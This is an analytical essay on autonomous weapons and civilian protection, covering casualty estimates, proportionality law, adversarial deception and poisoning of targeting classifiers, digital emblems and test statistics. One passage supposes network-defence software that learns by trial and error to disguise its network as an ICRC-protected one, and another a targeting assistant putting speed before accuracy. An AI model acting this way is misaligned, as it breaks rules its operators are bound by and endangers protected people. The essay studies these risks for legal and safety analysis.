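Finally, planners look for ways to reduce the harm. They can choose a smaller warhead, delay the fuse so that the weapon explodes underground, attack from a direction that would make a miss land in a field, or wait until fewer people are nearby. After each change they repeat the estimate.

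The arithmetic is simple. For each person, planners estimate the chance that the strike kills them, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths. Suppose three people are standing near a target in full view, each with a 0.3 chance of being killed. Planners expect four more people in the house next door, each with a 0.2 chance. The expected number of deaths is

3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7

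Almost half of the expected deaths are among people nobody has seen. The table shows how this figure changes with the plan, and how it changes if the assumption about the house is wrong. The smaller warhead is assumed to cut the chance of death to 0.1 outside and 0.05 inside.

| Situation | Expected deaths among visible people | Expected deaths among unseen people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
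| Wait until the visible people leave | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strike now with a smaller warhead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wait and use the smaller warhead | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strike now, but 12 people are in the house | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

A weapon that detects people perfectly, but only where its camera can see them, would calculate 0.9 expected deaths for the first row. If it then waited for the street to clear, it would calculate zero, although the correct figure would be 0.8.

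The same average can also describe different situations. A house with an expected occupancy of four may be equally likely to be empty or to hold a family of eight. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the house is empty and 2.5 if the family is home, and a phone call to a neighbour might establish which is the case.

### Why the estimates go wrong

Lewis and Ilachinski describe several weaknesses in these estimates. Each estimate describes a single moment, and armed forces have no standard tool for checking whether anything relevant has changed by the time of the attack. The population figures come from a standard statistical model, and such models depend on ordinary routines that war disrupts. Planners cannot assume that civilians have fled, because in some confirmed incidents families were hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting.

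According to Lewis and Ilachinski, armed forces also do not use the results of strikes to calibrate the models. This may be the most serious weakness. If investigators routinely compared predicted deaths with real ones, they could find out whether a prediction of 1.7 usually meant one death or five. Without this comparison, faster software would produce estimates sooner, but their accuracy would remain untested.

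A strike can change who is nearby. In Afghanistan, second strikes on the same place sometimes hit people who had come to help the survivors. CNA's analysts found that forces had struck again because the first attack had not achieved its aim, not because they were targeting rescuers, as some news reports alleged. The forces had not adequately estimated who was there by the time of the second strike. A swarm of autonomous munitions would repeat this mistake if the later ones relied on an estimate made before the first explosion.

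Standard tactics can increase the danger too. Artillery crews are trained to fire their first rounds beyond the target, on the side away from their own troops, and then correct their aim. This protects the troops, but in a city the first rounds may land among civilians nobody has looked for. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that, if no friendly troops are close to the target, crews should look for signs of civilians and place the first rounds on the side of the target away from them.

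An autonomous weapon that searches a large area makes the estimate harder still, because planners do not know where it will strike. Suppose a loitering munition patrols a road of which 90% runs through open fields and 10% through a village. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 for a strike in the fields and 8 for a strike in the village. If the munition is equally likely to strike anywhere along the road, the average is 0.89. A commander might find that average acceptable, but it matches neither location, and the expected toll in the village is about nine times as high. The commander needs a separate estimate for each kind of place, or a weapon that stays out of the village.

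### When is the harm excessive?

An estimate of 1.7 deaths is a prediction, and evidence can show whether such predictions tend to be right. But to judge whether 1.7 deaths would be excessive, a commander has to weigh them, along with expected injuries and damage to civilian property, against the military advantage he anticipates. There is no common unit for measuring the harm and the advantage.

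Two commanders could therefore agree on the estimate and still disagree about whether to strike. Most people would probably find 1.7 expected deaths excessive for destroying a single supply lorry, but acceptable for destroying a launcher about to fire rockets into a city. Many cases lie between these two, and more accurate sensors would not show whether the expected deaths were excessive.

Armed forces have nonetheless used numbers to manage these decisions. The United States used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer had to approve a strike. The strike in the example would go to a higher headquarters under a cut-off of one but not under a cut-off of five. The harm could be excessive in either case, because the cut-off only determines who makes the judgement. Officers may, however, come to treat any number below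 it as acceptable. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine.

A fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each type of target replaces the judgement about a particular attack. Abraham's sources said that early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by Lavender. The army says it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually.

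### Military advantage can change after launch

An autonomous weapon's sensors may identify a bridge, but they cannot measure the military advantage of destroying it. That advantage may be very large if an enemy column is about to cross, and close to nothing an hour after the column has crossed, although the bridge looks the same. The advantage depends on the enemy's plans, the attacker's plans and the other routes across the river.

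The proportionality judgement also depends on events away from the target, including what other weapons have done. Destroying the only radar that protects an airfield may allow an air attack on the airfield. If another munition has already destroyed the airfield, or the two sides have just agreed a ceasefire, the same strike achieves little. Expected civilian harm that was proportionate at launch can therefore become excessive even if no more civilians come near the target.

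Some older weapons share this problem. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that nobody can call off certain attacks once they have begun, for example when an artillery shell is already in flight. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two specialists in military technology, who trace the problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger.

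The comparison is fair, but the delays differ greatly. A shell usually lands within a minute or two. The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article Jensen quotes. Much more can change in that time. Jensen himself writes that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or what they detect themselves. A weapon without a communication link can only use its own sensors, which will not detect a ceasefire.

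### Should software make part of the assessment?

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that the law does not require a human to make the proportionality judgement. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis that either a person or a machine could complete. If a machine could do it at least as well as a person, the attack could be lawful. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best "humanly possible" one. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be an end in itself.

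Jensen also uses an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof to show that the person who releases a weapon may already do little of the legal work. A fighter pilot flies to a target that a planning team, including a lawyer, has approved. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot neither gathers intelligence about the target nor analyses the law.

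Ekelhof's example shows that pilots often rely on other people's judgement, but those people assessed the specific target in its location. If an autonomous weapon selects its own target, its planners may have assessed only a type of target and an area. The example therefore supports automating the delivery of a bomb more than automating the judgement of whether the harm would be excessive.

Jensen quotes a practical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian about training. A network learns to recognise tanks from pictures that people have labelled as tanks. To learn proportionality, it would need many past attacks labelled as excessive or not excessive. But the legal terms may be deliberately vague, to leave room for context and later challenge, so precise labels can hardly exist. Developers could use the verdicts of experienced commanders, but where commanders disagree,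 the software would learn whatever mixture of opinions its developers had chosen. Jensen argues that the law would permit a capable machine, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside legal reasoning and ethical deliberation. She argues that casualty models, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices already encourage this, and that AI adds speed and scale. A commander who receives a recommendation every few minutes may gradually stop making the judgement that the law requires of him.

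Dorsey acknowledges that the same tools can improve situational awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. She identifies a plausible risk but does not measure how often it occurs. The incidents CNA analysed also show that human planners missed many civilians before such software was widely used.

The parts of the proportionality judgement that resemble measurement are best suited to automation. Software can recalculate a weapon's effects when the angle of attack changes, count visible people and compare new images with old ones. It can do this in the seconds before impact, when a person could not. But judging the advantage of a strike requires knowledge of the whole operation, and deciding what is excessive requires a value judgement that someone must be accountable for.

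A cautious design would let software stop an attack but never approve one. The commander judges proportionality before launch and sets a limit on expected civilian deaths, and the weapon aborts if its estimate exceeds that limit. An error in this check would usually result in a missed opportunity rather than a death. But the check misses people who are in neither the sensor data nor the population model, and the limit may become outdated. If the commander accepted two expected deaths to stop a column at a bridge, the weapon would still attack if it estimated 1.7 deaths after the column had crossed. The limit would have to fall as the expected military advantage fell, or expire after a set time.

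### Alerts when civilians enter the area

Lewis and Ilachinski propose several uses of AI that follow this approach. They suggest software that would alert operators when:

- people or vehicles enter the area around a target
- new images differ from those used for the collateral damage estimate, for example because more cars are parked beside a building
- a vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one that the operators were originally following
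- a protected symbol, such as a red cross, is visible.

The alert for people and vehicles addresses one of the leading causes of civilian harm found in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments before a strike, so they may not notice someone approaching from outside the picture until it is too late to abort or steer the weapon away. In Afghanistan, forces responded by switching to a wider view before deciding to fire. Software could watch the wider view while the operator concentrates on the target.

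The area it would have to watch can be surprisingly large. Its radius is roughly the reach of the weapon's effects plus the distance a newcomer can travel before impact:

radius to watch = radius of effects + speed × time to impact

Suppose a weapon's effects reach 30 metres and the weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time, so the software must monitor a circle with a radius of 60 metres. A car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) covers 300 metres, so the radius must be 330 metres, which gives a circle with 121 times the area of the weapon's effects. A person may be only a few pixels across to a camera far enough away to see the whole circle.

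Alerting to the presence of civilians is easier than counting them all. If the rule is to stop whenever anyone enters, the software only has to detect one member of a group. With a 75% chance of detecting each person independently, it would notice at least one of four people 99.6% of the time, though it would still miss a lone pedestrian 25% of the time. This advantage shrinks in smoke or darkness, which can hide the whole group at once. It disappears if the rule is to continue until the number of civilians exceeds some limit.

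There is good evidence of the problem the alerts are meant to solve, but little that the alerts would work. Lewis and Ilachinski report no trial in which warnings about approaching civilians reduced casualties. The only field experiments they mention are Australian ones on recognising protected symbols. They consider existing object-recognition software suitable, and cite Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. Software has improved since their 2022 proposal, but an alert system also has to work in bad conditions without raising so many false alarms that operators ignore it.

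There is better evidence that changes in procedure can help. After analysts studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2009, commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, among other measures. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and continued to fall, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Part of the approach was "tactical patience", or taking more time to verify a situation when nothing requires immediate action. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected them of planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a different view, recognised that the diggers were children and did not fire.

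Lewis and Ilachinski also consider whether AI could have helped prevent the 2021 US strike on the aid worker's car in Kabul. An alert about people near the car, perhaps with an automatic pause in the attack, might have given the operators time to look again. Software that tracked civilian patterns of life might have given another warning, because the driver had reportedly stopped at his aid organisation that day. US analysts recorded visits to suspected enemy locations but had no equivalent process for places that suggested someone was harmless. This reconstruction is reasonable, but it was made in hindsight and does not establish that the operators would have received the warnings in time or acted on them.

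Low demand, more than cost or technical difficulty, may explain why such tools are rare. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they had not seen armed forces seeking equipment for its value in reducing civilian harm. Even precision-guided weapons, which can spare bystanders by missing less often, were bought to hit targets more effectively.

In an autonomous weapon without an operator, an alert would have to trigger the abort automatically. The weapon would also need enough time and fuel to turn away, and somewhere to come down without hitting anyone else.

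## Deception by the enemy and its effect on civilians

If a weapon turns away whenever it detects civilians, an enemy can protect a rocket launcher by making the weapon detect civilians who aren't there. Darkness and smoke cause random errors, but an enemy chooses the errors that help him and repeats the deceptions that work.

### Who pays for each deception

| Deception | What the weapon does | Who gains | Who pays |
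|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage makes a target look like nothing | Misses it | The enemy | The attacker |
| A decoy makes nothing look like a target | Attacks a dummy | The enemy | The attacker, and anyone near the dummy |
| Disguise makes a fighter look protected | Holds fire | The enemy | The attacker, and later the people who really are protected |
| Spoofing makes a civilian or civilian object look like a target | Attacks it | The enemy, if this wastes the attacker's weapons or discredits him | Civilians |

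Camouflage and decoys mainly make targets harder to hit, and Russian forces in Ukraine use both. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe, describes military vehicles painted with vivid stripes that may hide them from Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, told Chapple that the stripes make the vehicles unlike the images the drones' software learned from. This is a deliberate distribution shift. Humphreys expects each paint job to work only briefly, presumably because Ukraine can retrain the software on pictures of striped trucks. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russia has also put mannequins in trenches, where they could draw fire away from real positions.

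An attacker who strikes a decoy launcher in an empty field wastes one munition. If the decoy is in a village, the strike can also kill people who live beside it. Their deaths bring almost no military advantage, because the launcher that seemed to justify the risk is a dummy.

Spoofing harms civilians directly. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik imagines an occupied town where sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers on their way home from market. Each villager is carrying a turtle figurine handed out by the occupier's enemy, and the pattern on it makes the guns' software classify it as a rifle. The outcry forces the occupier to withdraw the guns, which helps its enemy.

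Few armies would admit to wanting civilian deaths, but an enemy can cause them through indifference. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes an enemy who wants a weapon to waste its shots and doesn't care whether they hit trees, barrels or people. Misdirecting a weapon this way is technically easier than choosing the victims, since any wrong target will do. It happened without AI in the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably just wanted to divert the bombs from military targets.

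### How a pattern misleads a classifier

An adversarial input is an image, object or signal designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. It works because features that mean nothing to a person can change a neural network's answer.

Suppose an invisible change to one pixel can raise the raw score for "rifle" by 0.0001. If someone changes 100,000 pixels, each in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by 10 points. In the softmax formula, a lead of 3 points is enough for 95% confidence. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most of its effects cancel out. Under small changes, real networks behave enough like simple sums for this to explain why a deliberate disturbance can do far more damage than an accidental one.

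An enemy in the field can alter only the objects in front of a drone's camera, not every pixel of its image, so physical versions of this deception use bold, visible patterns on a small area. Kwik took his turtle from a real experiment of this kind. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they rotated it.

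An enemy can also tamper with the data that the software learns from, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, so that the software works normally until it encounters a trigger the enemy has chosen. Kwik cites an experiment in which one added pixel made a system read any digit as an 8. Poisoning requires some access to the training data, whereas an adversarial input requires no access to the weapon. In both cases, a trick that works on one weapon is likely to work on every other weapon with the same software.

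### What physical tests have found

Researchers have mostly tested these patterns by pasting them into digital images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed one as a decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs from above, with and without the decal, at distances scaled to represent a drone's height. In the 21 pairs that matched the heights in their simulations (19 to 63 metres), the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector.

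The experiment cannot rule out the 12.1% success rate from simulation, because even a decal that worked 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about one in twenty such tests. The only success came at a scaled height below that range. In simulation, the decal's success rate against software that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel also fell with height, from 69% below 30 metres to under 4% above 50.

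Shrestha and colleagues also compared their decals with ordinary ones of the same size. Against detectors, the special designs had a success rate at most 2.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones, which means much of the apparent effect came from covering part of the vehicle, whatever the design. The researchers warn against applying the physical result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Tests on people have given mixed results. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 540 phone photographs of 30 printed patches, varying the light, the angle and the distance up to nine metres. The average precision for detecting people rose from 60 to 85 as the distance grew, so the patches lost much of their effect within nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high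 success rates across different distances and angles, with 20 trials of each combination. The patches and set-ups differed, so the two results need not conflict. But *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for presenting isolated successes that reveal little about where patches fail.

Distance limits how well a printed pattern on a jacket can deceive a drone. From a height at which a raised arm is narrower than a pixel, the pattern is also a blur. It could still deceive the drone late in a dive, when the camera is close.

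Software can also include defences, such as finding and removing suspicious patches. On digital images with patches, Zheng and colleagues found that undefended detectors scored about 31 on average for detecting people, and the best defence raised this to about 77. One of the strongest defences took around 30 seconds per image, too slow for a munition in its dive. Patches designed with a defence in mind can still get past much of it.

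These digital tests assumed that the patch's maker had full knowledge of the detector. That may be realistic in war, because weapons fail and the enemy can examine them, as Ukraine did with the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia.

All the physical tests above measured how well a pattern hides something, not how often one could make a civilian look like a fighter. The turtle remains the best-known demonstration of that second kind of deception. Spoofing plausibly endangers civilians, but this danger is much less well measured than the danger to the attacker's success.

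### Does a second sensor help?

According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a study of attacks on infrared systems, patterns that fool ordinary cameras do not carry over directly to thermal ones. Combining sensors should therefore make deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the weapon combines them.

Suppose an enemy can fool the camera half the time and the radar one time in ten, independently, and both sensors are otherwise always right.

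| The weapon attacks if | Chance that a disguised tank escapes | Chance that a spoofed civilian lorry is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors indicate a target | 55% | 5% |
| Either sensor indicates a target | 5% | 55% |

If the weapon attacks only when both sensors identify a tank, the enemy can hide a tank by fooling either sensor but must fool both to endanger a civilian lorry. If one sensor's identification is enough, the enemy must fool both sensors to hide a tank but only one to endanger the lorry. The designer's choice between these rules therefore largely determines whether deception harms the attacker or civilians.

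Many real systems merge the sensors' data instead of taking a vote, and the result may depend much more on one sensor than the other. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) simulated eight ways of disturbing camera images and three of disturbing radar data on recorded drives. They found a clear asymmetry in how well the systems withstood attacks and concluded that adding a sensor does not by itself guarantee robustness. Their data came from cars, so the exact results may not apply to weapons, but weapon designers who merge sensor data face the same problem.

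### Who is responsible when deception diverts fire?

Article 37(2) of Protocol I permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. If a decoy draws a bomb onto a house, the law normally treats whoever dropped the bomb as the attacker. A hacker who takes full control of an enemy drone, however, becomes the attacker and assumes all of an attacker's duties. An adversarial input falls between these cases because it influences the weapon without taking it over, so each side could blame the other.

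The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding 2020 text by legal experts, holds the deceiver responsible if he chooses what the weapon will hit, or if he intends it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees that it will strike indiscriminately, the weapon's owner remains the attacker. Kwik would go further and treat the deception as an attack whenever the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm. He argues that the deceiver may be the only person able to take precautions, because the owner often cannot detect the pattern until the weapon has made its mistake.

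Under Kwik's proposal, handing out the turtles is an attack on civilians and plainly unlawful. Making a weapon detect tanks that aren't there is an attack if people are likely to die where the shots land. The deceiver then has to take precautions and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Hiding soldiers from a weapon usually isn't an attack, because it reduces the weapon's violence. Poisoning is harder to classify, since an enemy who corrupts software months in advance may not know where its owner will use it.

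A countermeasure that does not count as an attack still has legal limits. Articles 48, 57(1) and 58 require each side to distinguish civilians from military targets, take constant care to spare them and protect those under its control from the effects of attacks. Kwik concludes that an enemy may not use a countermeasure if it will obviously cause a weapon to attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. But the proportionality rule applies only to attacks, so the enemy need not weigh less obvious harm to civilians against the military advantage.

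Kwik's test fills a gap, although it is a proposal and not settled law. Its weakness is that the facts it depends on are hard to prove. In his own story, investigators need weeks to connect the deaths with the figurines, and they would still have to establish what the enemy foresaw. Under the test, the weapon's owner must still keep checking that the weapon is reliable and guard against deceptions he can foresee.

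Article 51(7) bans using civilians as human shields to protect military objectives from attack. Kwik's first instinct is that faking the presence of civilians around the rocket launcher does not break this rule, because it puts nobody in danger. That seems right for a single attack, but if it happens often, attackers may stop believing their sensors when the civilians are real.

### When fighters imitate protective signs

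The law bans some disguises because they destroy trust in legal protection. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects someone and then betraying that belief, for example by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Misusing the red cross emblem is unlawful even if it deceives nobody. The law treats merely hiding among civilians more leniently. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese explain in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the law bans pretending to be a civilian mainly when someone does it to kill, injure or capture.

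The rules against perfidy assume a human victim. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that a machine cannot be deceived in the legal sense, because it has no beliefs and only executes its programming. In 2026 he and two colleagues argued the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They imagine an uncrewed convoy that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The opposing side's software holds fire, and the convoy releases loitering munitions that kill soldiers. They would call this perfidy because a false claim to protection caused the software to hold fire. The rule's purpose supports them, but its wording, which refers to leading an adversary "to believe", fits a person better.

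They worry most about what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably a weapon spares anyone who shows a protective sign, the more useful the sign becomes to fighters. If enough of them imitate it, designers may make the weapon give the sign less weight or ignore it. The weapon then attacks real medics and soldiers who really are surrendering.

Under the firing rule, if wrongly attacking someone is nine times as bad as hitting a target is good, the weapon should spare everyone who raises a white flag until more than 90% of the flags are false. But if each false ambulance would kill so many soldiers that stopping one does three times as much good as attacking a real one does harm, the rule favours firing once more than a quarter of the ambulances are false.

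The law limits how far designers can act on this calculation. Under Article 51(8), an attacker still has duties to civilians when the enemy breaks the rules, and Just Security makes the same point about misused emblems. Armies may still respond to one notorious ambush more strongly than the numbers justify. A single software update could extend that response to an entire fleet of autonomous weapons.

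The loop might start without anyone deciding to cheat. Kwik and Wiese describe software that defends military computer networks and learns by trial and error. If systems bearing the ICRC's name suffer fewer attacks, the software may learn to disguise its own network as one of them. The side using it would still be breaking the law, because the ban on misusing the emblem does not depend on intent.

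Civilians can do little in response. Fighters can capture a drone, test disguises on it and change their methods when one stops working, but civilians do not know which signs the software recognises or whether an update has removed one. Wearing a pattern that hides them from the camera might stop a weapon from aiming at them, but it would also leave them out of the count of bystanders, so the weapon could strike a vehicle beside them without detecting them.

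### Could a digital emblem break the loop?

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a painted red cross. Creating a valid signature requires a secret key held by an authority, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Designers would have less reason to discount a sign if they could check that it was genuine.

The ICRC is developing an emblem on this principle for computer systems. Its *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) says the emblem is meant to make protected digital assets more visible so that cyber operations spare them. Like a painted cross, the emblem does not block an attack. Linker's *ADEM Core Specification* (2026) sets out a draft format for network-connected infrastructure, such as a hospital's servers. According to Kwik and Wiese, a NATO cyber defence centre included the system in an exercise.

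The emblem is not yet an established standard. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) records the start of a new phase in Geneva in July 2026. A technical report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is due in January 2028, according to the agency's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. SecurityWeek reports concerns that the emblem could point attackers to poorly defended hospitals and that criminals or armies could misuse it.

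Protecting an ambulance from a drone would be harder than protecting a server. The drone would need a receiver, and the signal would have to be tied to that ambulance. Otherwise, fighters could record a genuine signal and replay it from an ammunition lorry. Including the time and position in the signed message would help if the drone checked them against what its camera detected. A dishonest authority could also sign a message for the lorry. Jamming could block the signal, so the weapon must never treat a missing emblem as evidence that something is a target. Just Security notes that the ICRC is also exploring a new emblem for use with autonomous weapons, but considers the technical hurdles in existing proposals high.

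Even a perfect system of certified transmitters would mainly help people and objects that someone can register in advance. It could keep enemy deception from endangering hospitals, ambulances and aid convoys. But a soldier who drops his rifle becomes protected within seconds, too quickly for anyone to issue him a certificate, and most civilians would have no transmitter. Both groups would still depend on signs that fighters can imitate.

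### Deception makes targeting harder too

An enemy has a much stronger reason to hide his tanks than to make a school bus look like one. Most of the deceptions and physical tests described here are meant to keep a weapon from finding its target or to make it attack a dummy. Considering only these direct effects, an active enemy probably adds more difficulty to hitting targets than to sparing civilians.

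An attacker's response to enemy deception can put more civilians at risk. Consider the system that flags 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width. If camouflage lowers every fighter's score by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, the system flags only 61% of fighters at the same threshold. To get back to 90%, the operator has to lower the threshold until the system flags 39% of civilians. In the town with 9,900 civilians, the number wrongly flagged rises from 990 to about 3,850, even though the enemy has done nothing to make any of them look like fighters. The operator can avoid this increase by accepting more missed targets or, if possible, by retraining the software to recognise the camouflage.

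People fall for deception too. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes dummy launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view, near better-hidden real ones, to mislead drone operators. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post near Pokrovsk in January 2025 because he knew Russian forces were listening.

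But people and machines tend to be fooled by different things. A convincing dummy launcher may fool both, while a printed pattern that confuses a network may look like decoration to a person. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) therefore discusses humans as "fail-safe" actors against adversarial attacks. To provide this protection, a person needs a clear picture, time to look at it and the power to stop the weapon. An operator watching the market road in Kwik's story could have recognised the turtles, but only if the sentry guns had held fire until he looked.

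## What testing can and cannot show

Testers can use a firing range, some old tanks and a few dozen trials to measure how often a weapon hits tanks. Measuring how often it attacks people it should spare takes far more trials, because a weapon that a careful army would buy rarely does this, and testers learn little from each trial in which it doesn't.

Suppose a weapon attacks 90 of the 100 tanks in a test. It would then probably attack between 84% and 96% of tanks overall, a range narrow enough for planning. Suppose it also attacks none of 100 civilians. A weapon that wrongly attacks one civilian in 1,000 would produce this result about 90% of the time (0.999^100), but a weapon that attacks one in 50 would still produce it 13% of the time. Testers who see no errors therefore can't be sure which of these weapons they have, although the second attacks civilians 20 times as often.

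### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks a protected person in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a wrongful attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find an upper limit for *p*, testers look for the value at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

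(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that a weapon with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of a town with 9,900 civilians.

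| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 trials a day | Civilians wrongly flagged in the town at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 1 |

The system could mistake only about 1 in 1,000 civilians for fighters if 90% of the people it identified as fighters in that setting were to be fighters, without it missing more of them. To confirm that error rate, testers would need about 3,000 trials on civilians with no false positives.

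A weapon must also be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If the requirement is an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a weapon with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. For a 95% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000. Testers can allow for errors by running a longer test, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials if there is one error, or 6,300 if there are two.

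These numbers are easier to reach without live weapons. Testers can run the software on an unarmed drone or on recorded video, and a computer that processes ten images a second gets through 30,000 in under an hour. It is harder to find 30,000 independent images that resemble what the weapon will encounter in war.

### Repeated images and missing groups

Suppose testers take 100 images of each of 30 volunteers. The images of one volunteer all show the same face, clothes and build. If the software always treats those 100 images alike, the 3,000 images amount to only 30 trials, and finding no errors only rules out error rates above about 10%.

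Usually the images are partly independent. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials they are worth with the formula

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of images of each person and *ρ* measures how alike the software's errors on them are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 images each and a *ρ* of just 0.1, the 3,000 images are worth about 275 trials, and the upper limit is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

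An average error rate can also hide a dangerously high rate for one group of people. If testers divide 3,000 independent trials equally among ten groups, each group gets 300, enough to rule out an error rate above 1% for that group. An army that sends the weapon to a region where almost everyone belongs to just one of these groups can rely only on the 1% figure. The trials provide no figure for groups the testers left out.

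What testers can learn about a weapon depends heavily on which objects they test it on. In an example from the Lieber Institute, a drone has a 99% success rate against armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Testing it on 29 school buses would give testers a 95% chance of discovering the problem. If they included no buses, they wouldn't discover it even after years of testing, and would report only the 99% success rate.

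Even carefully chosen tests can miss a dangerous combination of conditions. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which drones kill several civilians because of the patterns on their traditional clothing. The testers had included typical clothing from the region, but the error occurs only when a camera views the pattern from a particular angle.

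Five kinds of clothing, four kinds of weather, four times of day, five distances and five angles make 2,000 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take six million trials. Testers would need far fewer if errors always grew gradually from one condition to the next, but neural networks can fail abruptly. Kwik mentions a Tesla that did not detect a white lorry crossing the road against a bright sky.

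### Civilians under fire

Test results apply to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift can make them misleading even if the software hasn't changed and the testers made no mistakes.

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 0.01% of civilians who are upright and 2% of those who are crawling. In a test where 5% of the civilians crawl, it wrongly attacks about 0.11% of them overall. Under shellfire, perhaps half of civilians would crawl, and the overall rate would rise to about 1%, nine times the rate in the test.

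In war, people run, hide under blankets, carry relatives and dig through rubble, often in dust or smoke. Testers can reproduce the dust, but they cannot shell a town to find out how its residents move, and volunteers on a test range may move differently because they know nobody will kill them. Soldiers can act out a surrender well enough to reveal a weapon's gross failures, but they may hold the pose more clearly and for longer than a terrified person would.

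Kwik describes a similar problem in another hypothetical case, where officers under pressure write urgent requests to a software targeting assistant and it responds by putting speed before accuracy. He notes that testers could miss this even in a simulated emergency, because people may write differently when they know the emergency is simulated.

Tanks are much easier to stage in a test than civilians. A tank on a firing range has the same hull, weight and engine heat as the same model in battle, and testers can add camouflage, smoke or damage. The enemy may still invent a disguise that the testers didn't try. But testers can destroy as many old tanks as they can afford, and no ethical test can put real civilians in comparable danger.

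Real combat footage could fill part of the gap in testing because it shows how people behave under fire, and armies that fly camera drones collect a lot of it. But testing software on this footage requires knowing who in each scene was a civilian. If analysts mislabel a man carrying a pipe as a fighter with a launcher, software that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

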